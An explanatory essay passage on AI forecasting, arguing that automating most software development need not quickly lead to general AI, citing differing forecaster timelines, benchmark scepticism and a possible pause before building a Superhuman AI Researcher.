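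On the causal reading, AI may not be able to do most other jobs when it first automates software development, because that first system may be narrow. It would gain that ability later, after a delay of uncertain length. Kokotajlo's August dates imply a delay of a little over a year, and Lifland's imply about three years. By Reed's argument, it could be much longer for some kinds of work.

People who agree about progress in coding can still disagree about how long general AI will take to follow. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* points out that someone may expect general AI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks reveal little about how close general AI is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu take this kind of view in their essay for Mechanize, where they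 expect a long wait after AI takes over most coding. So a forecaster who is right about automated coding has not shown good judgement about what follows.

The delay also gives people time to intervene. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down before building a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they think the companies are not on track to make such a system share human goals. If governments or companies did this, AI might automate most programming without general AI following for many years. Automated programming would then not imply general AI, even if the forecasters were right about the technology, because they assumed no such slowdown.

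On the causal reading, the kind of software AI writes matters much more than whether it does 90 percent of the work. Most developers don't work on AI, so a system could do 90 percent of the world's software development by building payroll programs, shop websites and phone apps, and still be no help in designing a better training method. A system that did far less programming could speed up research at a single AI company enough to start the process that the forecasters describe.
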